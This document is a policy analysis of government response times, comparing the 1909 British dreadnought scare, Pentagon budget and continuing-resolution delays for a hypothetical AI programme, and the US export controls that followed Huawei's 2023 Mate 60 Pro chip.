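Germany's laws fixed how many ships it would begin each year, which made early orders easy to recognize. The 1906 navy law provided for three large ships a year and the 1908 law for four, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Over the same period, the British government cut its yearly programme from three large ships to two.

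### Reports on German industry, 1905–1908

In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Matthew Seligmann traced what the Admiralty, which ran the navy, knew and when. In September 1905 the naval attaché in Berlin, Reginald Allenby, reported that four private German yards could begin five large battleships at once and deliver ten within five years. His successor, Philip Dumas, estimated in October 1906 that six yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years.

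A dreadnought's heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than its hull, so the Admiralty also watched the Krupp works at Essen, which made most of them for the German navy. In August 1907 Dumas reported that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each for German government orders. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, thought that Germany could begin eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier, the Admiralty had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each taking two years.

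This was strategic warning, and it caused little alarm by itself. Germany might not intend to build more ships even if it could, and a shortage of money or political opposition could prevent it from doing so.

### From the first rumour to eight ships

On 23 July 1908 the American naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was considering an extra battleship that its budget did not fund. Dumas, the British attaché, was about to leave Berlin, and later wrote that he had passed on similar news in London in early August. The earliest British document to mention the rumour is a letter of 14 August from Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, to Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of it. Fisher expected to know the truth by November.

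The new attaché, Herbert Heath, toured the German naval ports that month. On 13 October the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that two battleships of the 1909 programme already had builders, although the orders were not due until April. Heath promptly confirmed the story in a private letter.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1908 | American attaché reports a possible extra battleship | – | 0 |
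| 13 October 1908 | German newspaper reports the early orders, and Heath soon confirms them | 82 | 82 |
| 15 January 1909 | The Sea Lords, the navy's senior admirals, sign a joint warning | 94 | 176 |
| 13 March 1909 | Budget proposals include four ships and four conditional ones | 57 | 233 |
| 8 July 1909 | Work begins on the keel of the first battleship | 117 | 350 |
| 26 July 1909 | The government commits to all eight | 18 | 368 |
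| 1 July 1911 | Contract deadline for the first two ships | 705 | 1,073 |

Counting from Fisher's letter instead of the American report would take 22 days off the totals. Counting from the newspaper report would make the lag to the full commitment 286 days.

The Sea Lords said in their statement that the German acceleration was real, and they called for countermeasures. They also let it be known that they would resign together if the government ignored them. Four days later one of them, Sir Alfred Winsloe, wrote privately to a fellow officer that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and could have 21.

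In March the cabinet responded with a navy budget of £35.1 million, an increase of £2.8 million, or about 9 per cent. *The Navy*, a cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, described the programme as four ships with "four more if wanted". The budget funded the first four, but for the others the government asked only for the power to order guns, armour and other materials.

McKenna told the Commons that Britain would have 16 dreadnoughts in 1911 and Germany 13. If Germany kept building early, it might have 17 by April 1912, and the conditional ships would then give Britain 20. Balfour thought Germany could have 21 by then, and perhaps 25.

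On 29 March the opposition moved a vote of censure to demand all eight ships at once. According to Hansard's *Vote of censure*, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied with information from Germany that it had promised only two of the four contracts early, would not seek bids for the other two until late summer, and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. The evidence for the worst forecasts was therefore weaker than it had been two weeks earlier.

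The government ordered the conditional ships anyway. Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy* reports McKenna's announcement on 26 July that their keels would be laid in April 1910 and that they should be complete by March 1912. He could point to only one German ship laid down early, but he gave a new reason for the order: Italy and Austria were each planning four dreadnoughts. The Admiralty also had private grounds for worry. In June it had learned that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which was needed for armour plate and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. All the main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

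### Why the reply was quick

The public standard saved time because politicians could discuss a shortage without first settling what kind of advantage mattered. Balfour could take the government's figures, change the assumed building time and calculate a different balance during the same debate. A year earlier, Asquith had also committed the government to building enough ships to prevent German superiority at the end of 1911 if there was a reasonable probability that Germany would carry out its programme.

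The industry was also ready. Arthur Lee, who moved the censure motion, said that British armour makers could produce 45,000 tons a year but had received orders for only 550 tons in 1907 and 13,915 in 1908, about 16 per cent of two years' capacity. Grey said that Britain could build more hulls and engines than Germany, and probably more heavy guns. Gun mountings were in doubt, but the Admiralty had already arranged for manufacturers to enlarge their plant within a few months. The first keel could therefore be laid only 117 days after the budget proposals. Hansard's *Naval programme 1909 10* gives the contract deadline for the first two ships as 1 July 1911, less than two years later.

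The Sea Lords' threat to resign was credible because they had acted together and put their warning in writing. McKenna's support made it stronger. He had come to the Admiralty as a critic of defence spending, and Seligmann writes that his demand for eight ships needed a credible threat of resignation behind it. If the minister and the admirals had resigned together, the opposition would have had an obvious line of attack.

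Public pressure came later, so it better explains the second four ships than the first. A Conservative MP, George Wyndham, coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government survived the censure motion by 353 votes to 134, but a by-election in Croydon at the end of March was more worrying. The Conservatives campaigned there for building the four extra dreadnoughts immediately, and their majority rose from 1,007 to 3,948, according to figures in Papers Past.

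Lee claimed that ordering all eight ships in March would give Britain 20 dreadnoughts by December 1911, about three months earlier than the government planned. Grey answered that ordering in March instead of July would not deliver the last ships any sooner, because the yards could not build them all at once. Waiting also left time to improve the designs. By July the Admiralty had decided to replace one of the planned battleships with a faster cruiser.

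### The economizers and the People's Budget

David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Winston Churchill, president of the Board of Trade, led the cabinet ministers who wanted to spend less on the navy. They thought four ships were enough for 1909 and that older battleships gave Britain a safe margin. The Liberals had come to power promising to economize and to pay for social reform, and building dreadnoughts made both harder.

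The dispute lasted for months and ended with a formula that *Surpassing the German Challenge* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) calls face-saving. The economizers could say that they had approved four ships, and the Admiralty could prepare for eight. It also moved most of the cost of the conditional ships into the next financial year, which began in April 1910. Lee complained that the keels would have to wait until then, although the yards could start by November.

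The cost appeared in the following year's navy budget, which Hansard (1910) gives as £40.6 million, a further increase of about £5.5 million. Hansard's *Navy estimates 1912 13* records Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, telling the Commons that a capital ship affected three successive years of spending, so a single year's budget was a poor guide.

Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of April 1909 raised taxes to pay for both the navy and social reform. The House of Lords rejected it that November, which led to a constitutional crisis and an election in January 1910. The budget became law in April 1910, a year after he introduced it. Work on the first ships could begin before then because the Commons authorized naval spending separately from the taxes. According to 1914-1918-online, the budget showed that Britain could raise enough money to stay ahead, whereas Germany found each increase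 harder to pay for.

### Ten German ships, not seventeen

At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German Imperial Naval Office, admitted that two shipyards had received early promises of contracts. The Schichau yard in Danzig was to build the battleship *Oldenburg*, and Blohm & Voss in Hamburg the battle cruiser *Goeben*. Tirpitz said he had wanted a better price, and that if Schichau began early, it did so to avoid dismissing workers. His office still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909.

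The Admiralty did not believe him, partly because he had always denied ordering ships early. But neither ship entered service ahead of schedule. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, not 17 or 21, and did not reach 21 until after the First World War began.

Most of the error came from the assumed building time. Balfour assumed that the early ships had been under construction since November 1908 and would take 24 months, so they would be ready in November 1910. On Tirpitz's dates, they would be ready in April 1912. Balfour's earlier start date accounts for five months of the 17-month difference, and his assumption of a 24-month building time instead of 36 accounts for the other twelve. Seligmann found that German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship.

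A year before the scare, Asquith told the Commons that Germany took 30 months to build a dreadnought and Britain took 24. In March 1909 he withdrew the claim that Britain was faster because he had learned how much German industry had grown, but his earlier estimate had been closer to the truth.

The factories were as good as the attachés reported, but the Admiralty had largely missed two causes of delay. A single combine, Krupp-Dillinger, made almost all the German navy's armour plate and often delivered it late. Tirpitz's office also delayed construction with hasty design changes, avoidable errors, and late or failed inspections. These problems were much harder for visitors to see than new workshops and cranes.

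The Admiralty knew that a ship could not be built faster than its slowest component, so it had watched Krupp's gun mountings closely. It did not apply the same test to German armour. Balfour insisted on using the same building time for both countries.

Britain's error had limited consequences because Germany's long-term programme was real. Grey calculated that it would eventually produce 33 dreadnoughts and said that Britain would have to build a new fleet in any case. The scare brought forward ships that Britain would probably have needed later, although building them sooner left less time to improve the designs and increased distrust between the two countries. In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26.

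The quick decision would not have protected Britain if the forecast had been right. By Churchill's later account, five of the eight ships were not ready until after the supposed danger had passed. If so, Britain had about 15 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, not the planned 20. That was plenty against the ten ships Germany actually had, but would have been too few against the 17 forecast.

### Contractors' gossip

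Lloyd George dismissed the evidence of secret German shipbuilding as "contractors' gossip", and several historians have shared his doubts. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on assumption and suspicion. Writing about the pre-war years in general, Nicholas Lambert suggested that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany for political and financial gain.

*Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, by the campaign project Arming All Sides, blames the scare on Herbert Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works. The company had invested in a plant for large guns but lacked orders for it. From May 1906 Mulliner repeatedly warned the government about Krupp's expansion, and on 3 March 1909 he met ministers at 10 Downing Street. The navy budget appeared ten days later. The project concludes that the meeting had a profound effect on policy.

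But the Sea Lords had signed their warning 47 days before that meeting. Seligmann also shows that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner from the start. An Admiralty official who read his 1906 letter asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and Slade noted in July 1908 that Mulliner's latest news only confirmed earlier reports. Mulliner may have helped persuade undecided ministers in March, but he did not start the alarm.

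Sir Trevor Dawson, whom the Admiralty did trust, also had an interest in new orders. He was a former naval officer and a senior manager at Vickers, a much larger arms firm that stood to gain from them. He went to Germany in late February 1909 to check Heath's reports. When Schichau refused to let him into its yard, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. The Admiralty seems to have trusted him because of his naval career, which was a weak reason. But he also reported that Blohm & Voss had not begun any additional warships, which he had little reason to say if he only wanted to sell guns. Tirpitz's admission is better evidence than either man's account because it went against his own interest.

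The early contracts were therefore real. Seligmann argues that the Admiralty also believed its own forecasts, which the contracts alone do not prove. McKenna risked his reputation as an economizer, and Winsloe had no reason to mislead a colleague in a private letter. An internal Admiralty publication still described the early contracts as fact in January 1913, long after anyone needed them to win an argument about money.

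This is good evidence of sincerity, but it does not explain why the Admiralty consistently interpreted the news in the worst way. The junior Sea Lords had already pressed for more naval spending in December 1907, before anyone had heard of early orders, so the reports supported what they already wanted. Seligmann allows that the intelligence may have confirmed existing suspicions, though he thinks prudence is the more likely explanation. Seligmann and Epkenhans write that recent researchers take the intelligence more seriously than earlier ones did, but Seligmann is one of those recent researchers.

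### Counting ships and measuring AI

Counting dreadnoughts helped the British government decide quickly, but it did not correct the mistaken building times behind the forecasts. A standard measure of AI capability would have the same weakness and be harder to define. In 1909 the government and opposition largely agreed on what to count and disagreed about dates, whereas DeepSeek V4's estimated lag depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Even a count of ships could become misleading. Grey warned that three or four German ships of an entirely new type might have qualities that no number of existing dreadnoughts could offset. Within months, a new AI model can change what is worth measuring.

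Britain also had much longer notice of new battleships than governments have of new AI models. The supposed danger would come in the spring of 1912, more than three and a half years after the first rumour, and nobody could hide a finished dreadnought. A developer can train an AI model privately and release it complete. At the Admiralty, 94 days passed between the newspaper report of early orders and the Sea Lords' warning, longer than Z.ai took in 2026 to follow GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

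AI models also differ from battleships in that people can run a single model on as many machines as they have, so the number of models a country has produced is a poor measure of its strength. Computing capacity is closer to what the attachés were counting, since data centres are large and take time to build. A government could set a public standard, such as having more AI computing capacity than any rival. But it would then need to know whether the rival had enough electricity, working software and skilled staff to use its chips, just as the Admiralty needed to know whether Krupp-Dillinger was delivering its armour on time.

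## How defence budgets delay new programmes

In 1909 British workers began the first of the extra battleships 117 days after the government proposed its naval budget. The Pentagon usually needs about two years to get the first money for a new programme. It plans and spends through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). Robert McNamara introduced the original version soon after the missile gap scare.

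Congress set up a commission to review the Pentagon's budget process, and its members and staff interviewed more than 400 people over two years. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) found that a new programme in fiscal 2025 had to begin as an idea in 2023 or earlier. Fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024, so even an idea from late 2023 would have waited most of a year for money. One Pentagon leader told the commission that the time it takes to approve and distribute funds gives adversaries an advantage in innovation.

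### One programme, from idea to contract

Suppose a rival reveals an AI breakthrough on 15 January 2027, and that same day a Pentagon official proposes a programme of AI agents to defend military networks. The president's budget for fiscal 2028 is due on 1 February, so it is almost finished. The official aims for fiscal 2029 instead.

| Phase | Work | End of phase | Days since the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
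| Planning | Pentagon leaders issue guidance on threats and priorities | March 2027 | About 75 |
| Programming | The armed services and agencies fit the programme into a five-year plan | August 2027 | About 230 |
| Budgeting | Officials cost the first year in detail, and the White House reviews it | 7 February 2028 | 388 |
| Congress | Committees and both chambers examine the request and vote on it | 1 October 2028 | 625 |
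| Execution | The money reaches the programme office, which signs a contract | 30 December 2028 | 715 |

In the second phase, the programme competes for money with everything else the Pentagon wants, from submarines to pay rises. The commission found that disputes often reach senior leaders late, which leaves them fewer alternatives and rushes the budget work that follows. In the last phase, the White House budget office releases the funds to the Pentagon, which divides them among its programmes. The 90 days allowed here for distributing the funds and awarding the contract are an assumption, and a difficult competition between suppliers could take much longer.

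This timeline assumes that Congress passes the budget on time. Congress may instead pass a continuing resolution, a temporary law that holds spending near last year's level. If that delays the full budget by 123 days, the money arrives on 1 February 2029 and the contract follows on 2 May, 838 days after the idea. The delay is about 15 per cent of that time. The Pentagon's own work before the request goes to Congress takes up 46 per cent, so passing the budget on time would not be enough to make the process fast.

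A January breakthrough also fits the budget calendar fairly well. If it came in September 2027, after the services had finished their plans, the programme would probably have to wait until fiscal 2030. Congress can add money that the president did not request, and the White House can amend a budget it has already sent. Either could bring the hypothetical programme into fiscal 2028 and save a year, but its supporters would have to persuade the committees in the spring of 2027, when the evidence of the breakthrough would be new and probably disputed. AI companies can commit their own money without waiting for any of these steps.

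### Continuing resolutions

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Defense Budget* (January 2026) that the Pentagon has operated under at least one of these temporary funding laws in all but 4 of the last 49 fiscal years. From fiscal 2011 to 2025, they were in force for an average of about 123 days a year, ranging from none in 2019 to 216 in 2017.

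The standard terms of a temporary budget forbid an agency to start activities that had no funding the year before. The Pentagon also may not use the money to begin producing a new item or to build an existing one faster. For a new programme, these bans matter more than the freeze on total spending, because an office can't start the programme even if its temporary budget has enough money for it.

GAO surveyed 74 programmes that were developing or buying equipment between fiscal 2022 and 2024. Continuing resolutions had affected the schedules of 36 of them, for example by delaying a contract or a delivery. Twenty-two reported financial effects, and 17 of those also reported delays. The other 33 programmes reported little or no effect.

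The survey shows that many programmes cope well with continuing resolutions, contrary to what defence secretaries' public complaints suggest. It does not show that continuing resolutions delay half of all Pentagon programmes, because the sample was not representative and the answers came from programme officials, who would naturally prefer budgets passed on time. It also gives no average delay in days. GAO chose its detailed case studies because it expected continuing resolutions to have affected them, and it acknowledges that the available data often don't allow a precise measure of the effect.

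GAO's spending data depend less on opinion. They cover fiscal 2013 to 2023, except for two unusual years, and show what share of its funds the Pentagon had committed in each quarter of the first year. "Long" means continuing resolutions lasted more than three months.

| Funds | Continuing resolutions | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Short | 12% | 29% | 23% | 20% | 84% |
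| Research and development | Long | 13% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 81% |
| Procurement | Short | 9% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| Procurement | Long | 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 67% |

After a long continuing resolution, research spending had almost caught up by the end of the year, but procurement was still seven points behind. Most of this money went to existing programmes, which can keep working at last year's rate. New programmes have no such rate, so the averages probably understate the effect on them.

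Delay can also raise costs. Officials at a base in San Antonio estimated one maintenance contract at $579,000, but the quoted price was $1,445,000 by the time full funding arrived. GAO notes that such increases can also come from inflation or a tighter schedule. Some military commands now plan exercises for later in the year because they expect a continuing resolution in the autumn. This avoids some disruption but crowds the exercises into fewer months.

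### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The US defence budget for fiscal 2026 was late at almost every stage. *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the dates. The president's request was due in February 2025, but the administration released it in pieces between 2 May and 26 June. Congress had passed no funding by 1 October, when the fiscal year began, so the Pentagon had no new annual funds for 42 days. A continuing resolution then ran from 12 November to 30 January 2026 and barred new research programmes. After another gap of a few days, the full budget of $839.2 billion became law on 3 February, 125 days into the fiscal year.

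In the meantime, the Pentagon could draw on unspent funds from earlier laws, which totalled $382.4 billion at the start of the year, but only for the purposes in those laws. To use this money for a new idea, an official would have had to show that the idea fell within one of those purposes.

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Pentagon sought most of the money for several of its priorities through reconciliation. One was the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones and other autonomous systems. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the group.

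Relying on a reconciliation bill for defence funding was a gamble from the start. Senate appropriators, who draft the annual spending bills, already doubted its prospects in June, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*. The same month, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested giving up some traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the bill failed, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

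The main budget was also late. On 1 September the House voted 370 to 48 for a continuing resolution lasting until 11 December (Edwards, 2026, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*). A few days later the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, told Breaking Defense that he expected the final decisions in the new calendar year (*With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress*). He was prepared to ask Congress to move some priorities into the main budget, which would mean cutting other investments or deferring them to fiscal 2028. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the Pentagon's drone effort, feared that DAWG would lose momentum if it got no funding.

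In mid-October, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Senate's draft defence bill in mid-November contained $3 billion in additional annual funding for DAWG, less than 6 per cent of the original request (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). On 23 November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress was out of time for reconciliation.

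By then most of the discussion was about another continuing resolution. The White House asked for exceptions that would let 22 Pentagon programmes grow or begin during the temporary budget. The list included missile defence, submarines and some counter-drone programmes (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Such exceptions can get around the ban on new programmes, but Congress must agree to each one. The administration suggested a new end date of 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The March date would bring the total time under temporary budgets to 182 days, about two months more than the recent average.

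On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the temporary budget with the annual defence policy bill. Negotiators had not settled the Pentagon's total for the year and were discussing whether to block money for offensive operations against Iran (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Pentagon leaders had defended the request before a House committee on 29 April. More than seven months later, DAWG's funding was still undecided and could be anywhere from $3 billion to $53 billion.

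Even a successful reconciliation bill might not have led to quick spending. Congress had used the same procedure in July 2025 to give the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons programme $156.2 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises officials for having committed only half of it almost a year later, and notes that a continuing resolution does not renew such one-off money. The committee has a reason to find fault, because it controls annual spending but has less power over reconciliation. Commitments also rose to $142 billion by the end of September 2026. Still, the slow start suggests that planning purchases and signing contracts take time even when a large sum is available.

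### Faster ways to get money

The Pentagon has several ways to act before the next regular budget. Some provide money, while others only speed up spending, so a new programme may need more than one.

| Route | Case | Start and end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving existing funds | Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | Full-year budget, 23 March 2024, to contract deadline in April | At most 38 |
| Supplemental appropriation | Aid for Ukraine | Request, 28 April 2022, to law, 21 May 2022 | 23 |
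| Supplemental appropriation | Aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan | Request, 20 October 2023, to law, 24 April 2024 | 187 |
| Flexible contract | Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine | Launch of the US vaccine programme, 15 May 2020, to agreement, 22 July 2020 | 68 |
| Rapid acquisition | Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq | Top priority, 2 May 2007, to about 1,500 in Iraq at year's end | 243 |

Reprogramming means moving money from one programme to another. The Pentagon can make small changes by itself, but larger ones, and normally any that start a new programme, need approval from the defence committees. The Pentagon also has to find the money in another programme. In June 2026 the House agreed to move classified air force funds to the E-7 radar aircraft but stopped a transfer from the navy (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*). The Marine Corps case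 was easier because the vehicles were an existing programme and Congress had just passed the full budget.

Replicator, an earlier drone effort whose work DAWG took over, shows how reprogramming can help a new project before it has its own budget. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, too late for the usual budget process, and planned to draw on existing programmes and funds. In March 2024, 206 days after the announcement, Congress released a spending bill with $200 million for it. *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (Albon, 2024) reports that this was far less than the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had predicted that month. Albon saw a sign that the rest might come by another route.

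A supplemental appropriation is a spending law outside the annual budget. It can provide large sums for new purposes, and Congress can pass it quickly when members agree. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed $40 billion in emergency funding. Of the two Ukraine requests, the later one took 164 days longer, even though Congress had already been funding the war for more than a year. By then many House Republicans opposed more aid or wanted border measures in return. Funding in response to a warning about a rival's AI would probably move more like the later Ukraine request, since there might be no attack to unite people.

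Flexible contracts, which the Pentagon calls other transaction agreements, are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. They suit technology companies that don't want to use the government's accounting methods. Pfizer's agreement for 100 million vaccine doses took this form, but Congress had already provided emergency money for the pandemic and Pfizer was already developing the vaccine. A flexible contract cannot supply funds or lift the ban on new programmes, so it would shorten only the last 90 days of the invented AI programme.

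Rapid-acquisition rules let officials skip or shorten some reviews, usually for an urgent need or a fairly mature technology. One of these procedures still allows up to five years to develop a prototype or field equipment. The mine-resistant vehicles arrived quickly once Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top priority and Congress provided billions of dollars. However, Marines in Iraq had asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005, more than two years before Gates's order. Gates greatly shortened the execution step, but his predecessors had already lost time over the decision.

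The hypothetical programme could probably start soonest as a small trial inside an existing AI or cyber-defence programme whose legal purpose was broad enough to cover it. The trial could begin within weeks, but a full programme costing billions would still need a new vote in Congress.

### Which reforms have taken effect

The commission wanted to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System that tied budgets more closely to strategy and made it easier to move money during the year. That has not happened, and GAO still described PPBE as the Pentagon's process in January 2026. But Congress did make a smaller change for fiscal 2024, letting the Pentagon move up to $15 million without prior approval, up from $10 million. In January 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to carry out recommendations within its own power, such as better training and data sharing.

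The proposal most helpful to a new AI programme would let it begin under a continuing resolution if the president had requested it and the relevant House and Senate committees had approved it. If the committees approved the hypothetical programme by the summer of 2028, it could sign its contract on day 715 instead of day 838. Congress has not made this a standard rule. It changed the limits on new programmes in the law that funded the Pentagon for the rest of fiscal 2025, but the next continuing resolution restored the ban.

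The proposal would also have done little for DAWG in the autumn of 2026, because it depends on committee approval and one committee was late. Three of the four main defence committees had reviewed the fiscal 2027 request by August, as McDougall (2026) noted in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, but the Senate's draft spending bill did not appear until November.

The commission was also concerned that operating funds usually expire after a year, which encourages offices to spend what is left on low priorities. The Senate's draft bill for 2027 would allow two years to spend about $2 billion on repairing and modernizing buildings. This would partly address the concern, but the bill is not yet law and the change would cover only a tiny part of the budget.

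### The case for slow budgets

The US Constitution forbids the government to spend money without a law, so some of the delay is deliberate and gives elected legislators a chance to refuse. In December 2026 legislators were using this power over the war with Iran, because a president who can pay for military operations without Congress has much less reason to listen to it. China's leaders face no comparable legislative check on state funding, but fewer people there can stop a bad idea.

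Delay can also protect a government from acting on a false alarm. American analysts took nearly four years to correct the missile gap estimates, so a two-year budget process would have been too short to prevent every mistake. But it would have given officials two more chances to ask what the spending was for.

The commission wanted a new system, but it credited PPBE with making leaders consider costs several years ahead and with bringing in many points of view. Planning that far ahead matters for AI because a programme that looks cheap in its first year may need expensive computing for a decade. The Senate appropriators warned that long contracts for immature designs would leave less money for unexpected needs. Large requests also deserve some suspicion. Linda Bilmes, a budget specialist at Harvard, told The New York Times that the $1.5 trillion figure had no grounding in military need.

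These are good arguments for taking time to examine a programme, but a continuing resolution adds time without much examination. It stops sound and foolish programmes alike, often because of an unrelated dispute. It can even make waste more likely, because offices that receive their money late have fewer months to spend it carefully. Cutting the 123 days would therefore weaken oversight only a little, whereas cutting the 237 days that Congress has to study the request could weaken it considerably. The Pentagon's 388 days are harder to judge, since some of that time goes to comparing alternatives and some to circulating documents until everyone agrees.

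## Huawei's 2023 phone chip and the pace of US export controls

Export controls should be among the quicker government responses to a rival's gain, because the Commerce Department can issue them without a new budget or a vote in Congress. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone launched on 29 August 2023, is a good test of this. New American rules followed 49 days later, but they mostly addressed problems that predated the phone. The broadest measure taken in response to the phone came 15 months after its launch.

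### A chip that SMIC was not supposed to make

The label "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any part. Each new generation fits more transistors into the same area, so a chip can do more work for the same power. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in one pass. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes complete EUV machines, and none have gone to China, because the Dutch government reportedly agreed with Washington in early 2020 to refuse the export licence. Older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, can still produce 7-nanometre chips by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass raises the cost and the risk of defects.

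The phone's 7-nanometre chip was not state of the art in 2023. TSMC of Taiwan was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips by 2018, and Huawei was already selling phones that used them. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the new phone caused alarm because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made its processor. Since December 2020 the United States had tried to stop SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nanometres. The controls of 7 October 2022 were supposed to push Chinese chipmakers back to an even older generation, but SMIC had moved forward. The same production line could make AI chips, and the Chinese military could use its output. Huawei also launched the phone while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China.

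### The warning in a Bitcoin machine

SMIC's progress was public knowledge more than a year before the phone's launch. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found SMIC's 7-nanometre technology in a Bitcoin-mining machine (*SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*). TechPowerUp reported the news on 21 July 2022 in *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design*. CSIS thinks SMIC may have been selling such chips as early as July 2021. In *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, Clarke wrote that informed people in the industry had fully expected the chip, because they had long known that customers were sending SMIC designs for the process. American policymakers were in a similar position with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

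The finding was good evidence that SMIC was getting past the American limit, but weak evidence that it could supply a major phone company. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that one of the three key spacings on the chip was larger than in TSMC's 10-nanometre process and the other two were the same. A mining chip is also easier to make than a phone processor because it lacks dense memory. TechInsights' own Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, expected SMIC's output to be very limited.

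The first China-wide chip controls came 78 days after the news. They were probably not a reply to it, since officials had already signalled in speeches that year that more controls were coming.

### The first 49 days

| Date | Event | Days after the 2022 report | Days after the phone's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2022 | News of SMIC's 7-nanometre mining chip | 0 | – |
| 7 October 2022 | First China-wide chip controls | 78 | – |
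| 29 August 2023 | Huawei launches the Mate 60 Pro | 404 | 0 |
| 4 September 2023 | TechInsights identifies the phone's chip | 410 | 6 |
| 19 September 2023 | Raimondo testifies to Congress | 425 | 21 |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS revises the 2022 controls | 453 | 49 |
| Late 2023 | Letters stop sales to SMIC's best plant | At most 528 | At most 124 |
| 7 May 2024 | Intel and Qualcomm lose licences to supply Huawei | 656 | 252 |
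| 2 December 2024 | New controls on Huawei's and SMIC's networks | 865 | 461 |

Huawei's advertising did not mention the phone's processor, so identifying it required a teardown. According to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), TechInsights shared its finding on 4 September. The Commerce Department sought more information about the chip as part of a wider government review. On 14 September Rubio (2023), then a Republican senator, urged Raimondo to tighten the restrictions and revoke the licences of companies that sold to Huawei and SMIC.

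Five days later Raimondo told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the news had upset her. She added that the government had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale" (*Chips on the Table*, hearing transcript, 2024).

Whether she was right depends on what counts as scale. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC's two advanced plants could process 35,000 wafers a month and that about a third of this capacity went to 7-nanometre chips. Others put the yield, the share of chips that work, at about 50 per cent. If a wafer holds 550 phone chips, as CSIS assumes, monthly output was

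35,000 × 1/3 × 550 × 0.5 ≈ 3.2 million chips,

or about 38 million a year. That would have covered the roughly 20 million phones with the new chip that Huawei expected to sell in 2023, but not the 60 million phones it hoped to sell in 2024. These are rough figures from anonymous sources, and Raimondo may not have had them. But three weeks after the launch, a lack of evidence was not a strong reason to think that output was small.

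BIS issued three rules on 17 October, none of them specific to the phone, and summarized them in a later update to an information page (BIS, 2022). The first extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment. The second changed the limits on AI chips. The 2022 limits had depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia had slowed those connections and kept selling otherwise powerful chips to China. BIS dropped that criterion and added a limit on computing power per unit of area. The third rule added 13 companies to the Entity List, all connected with two Chinese designers of AI chips.

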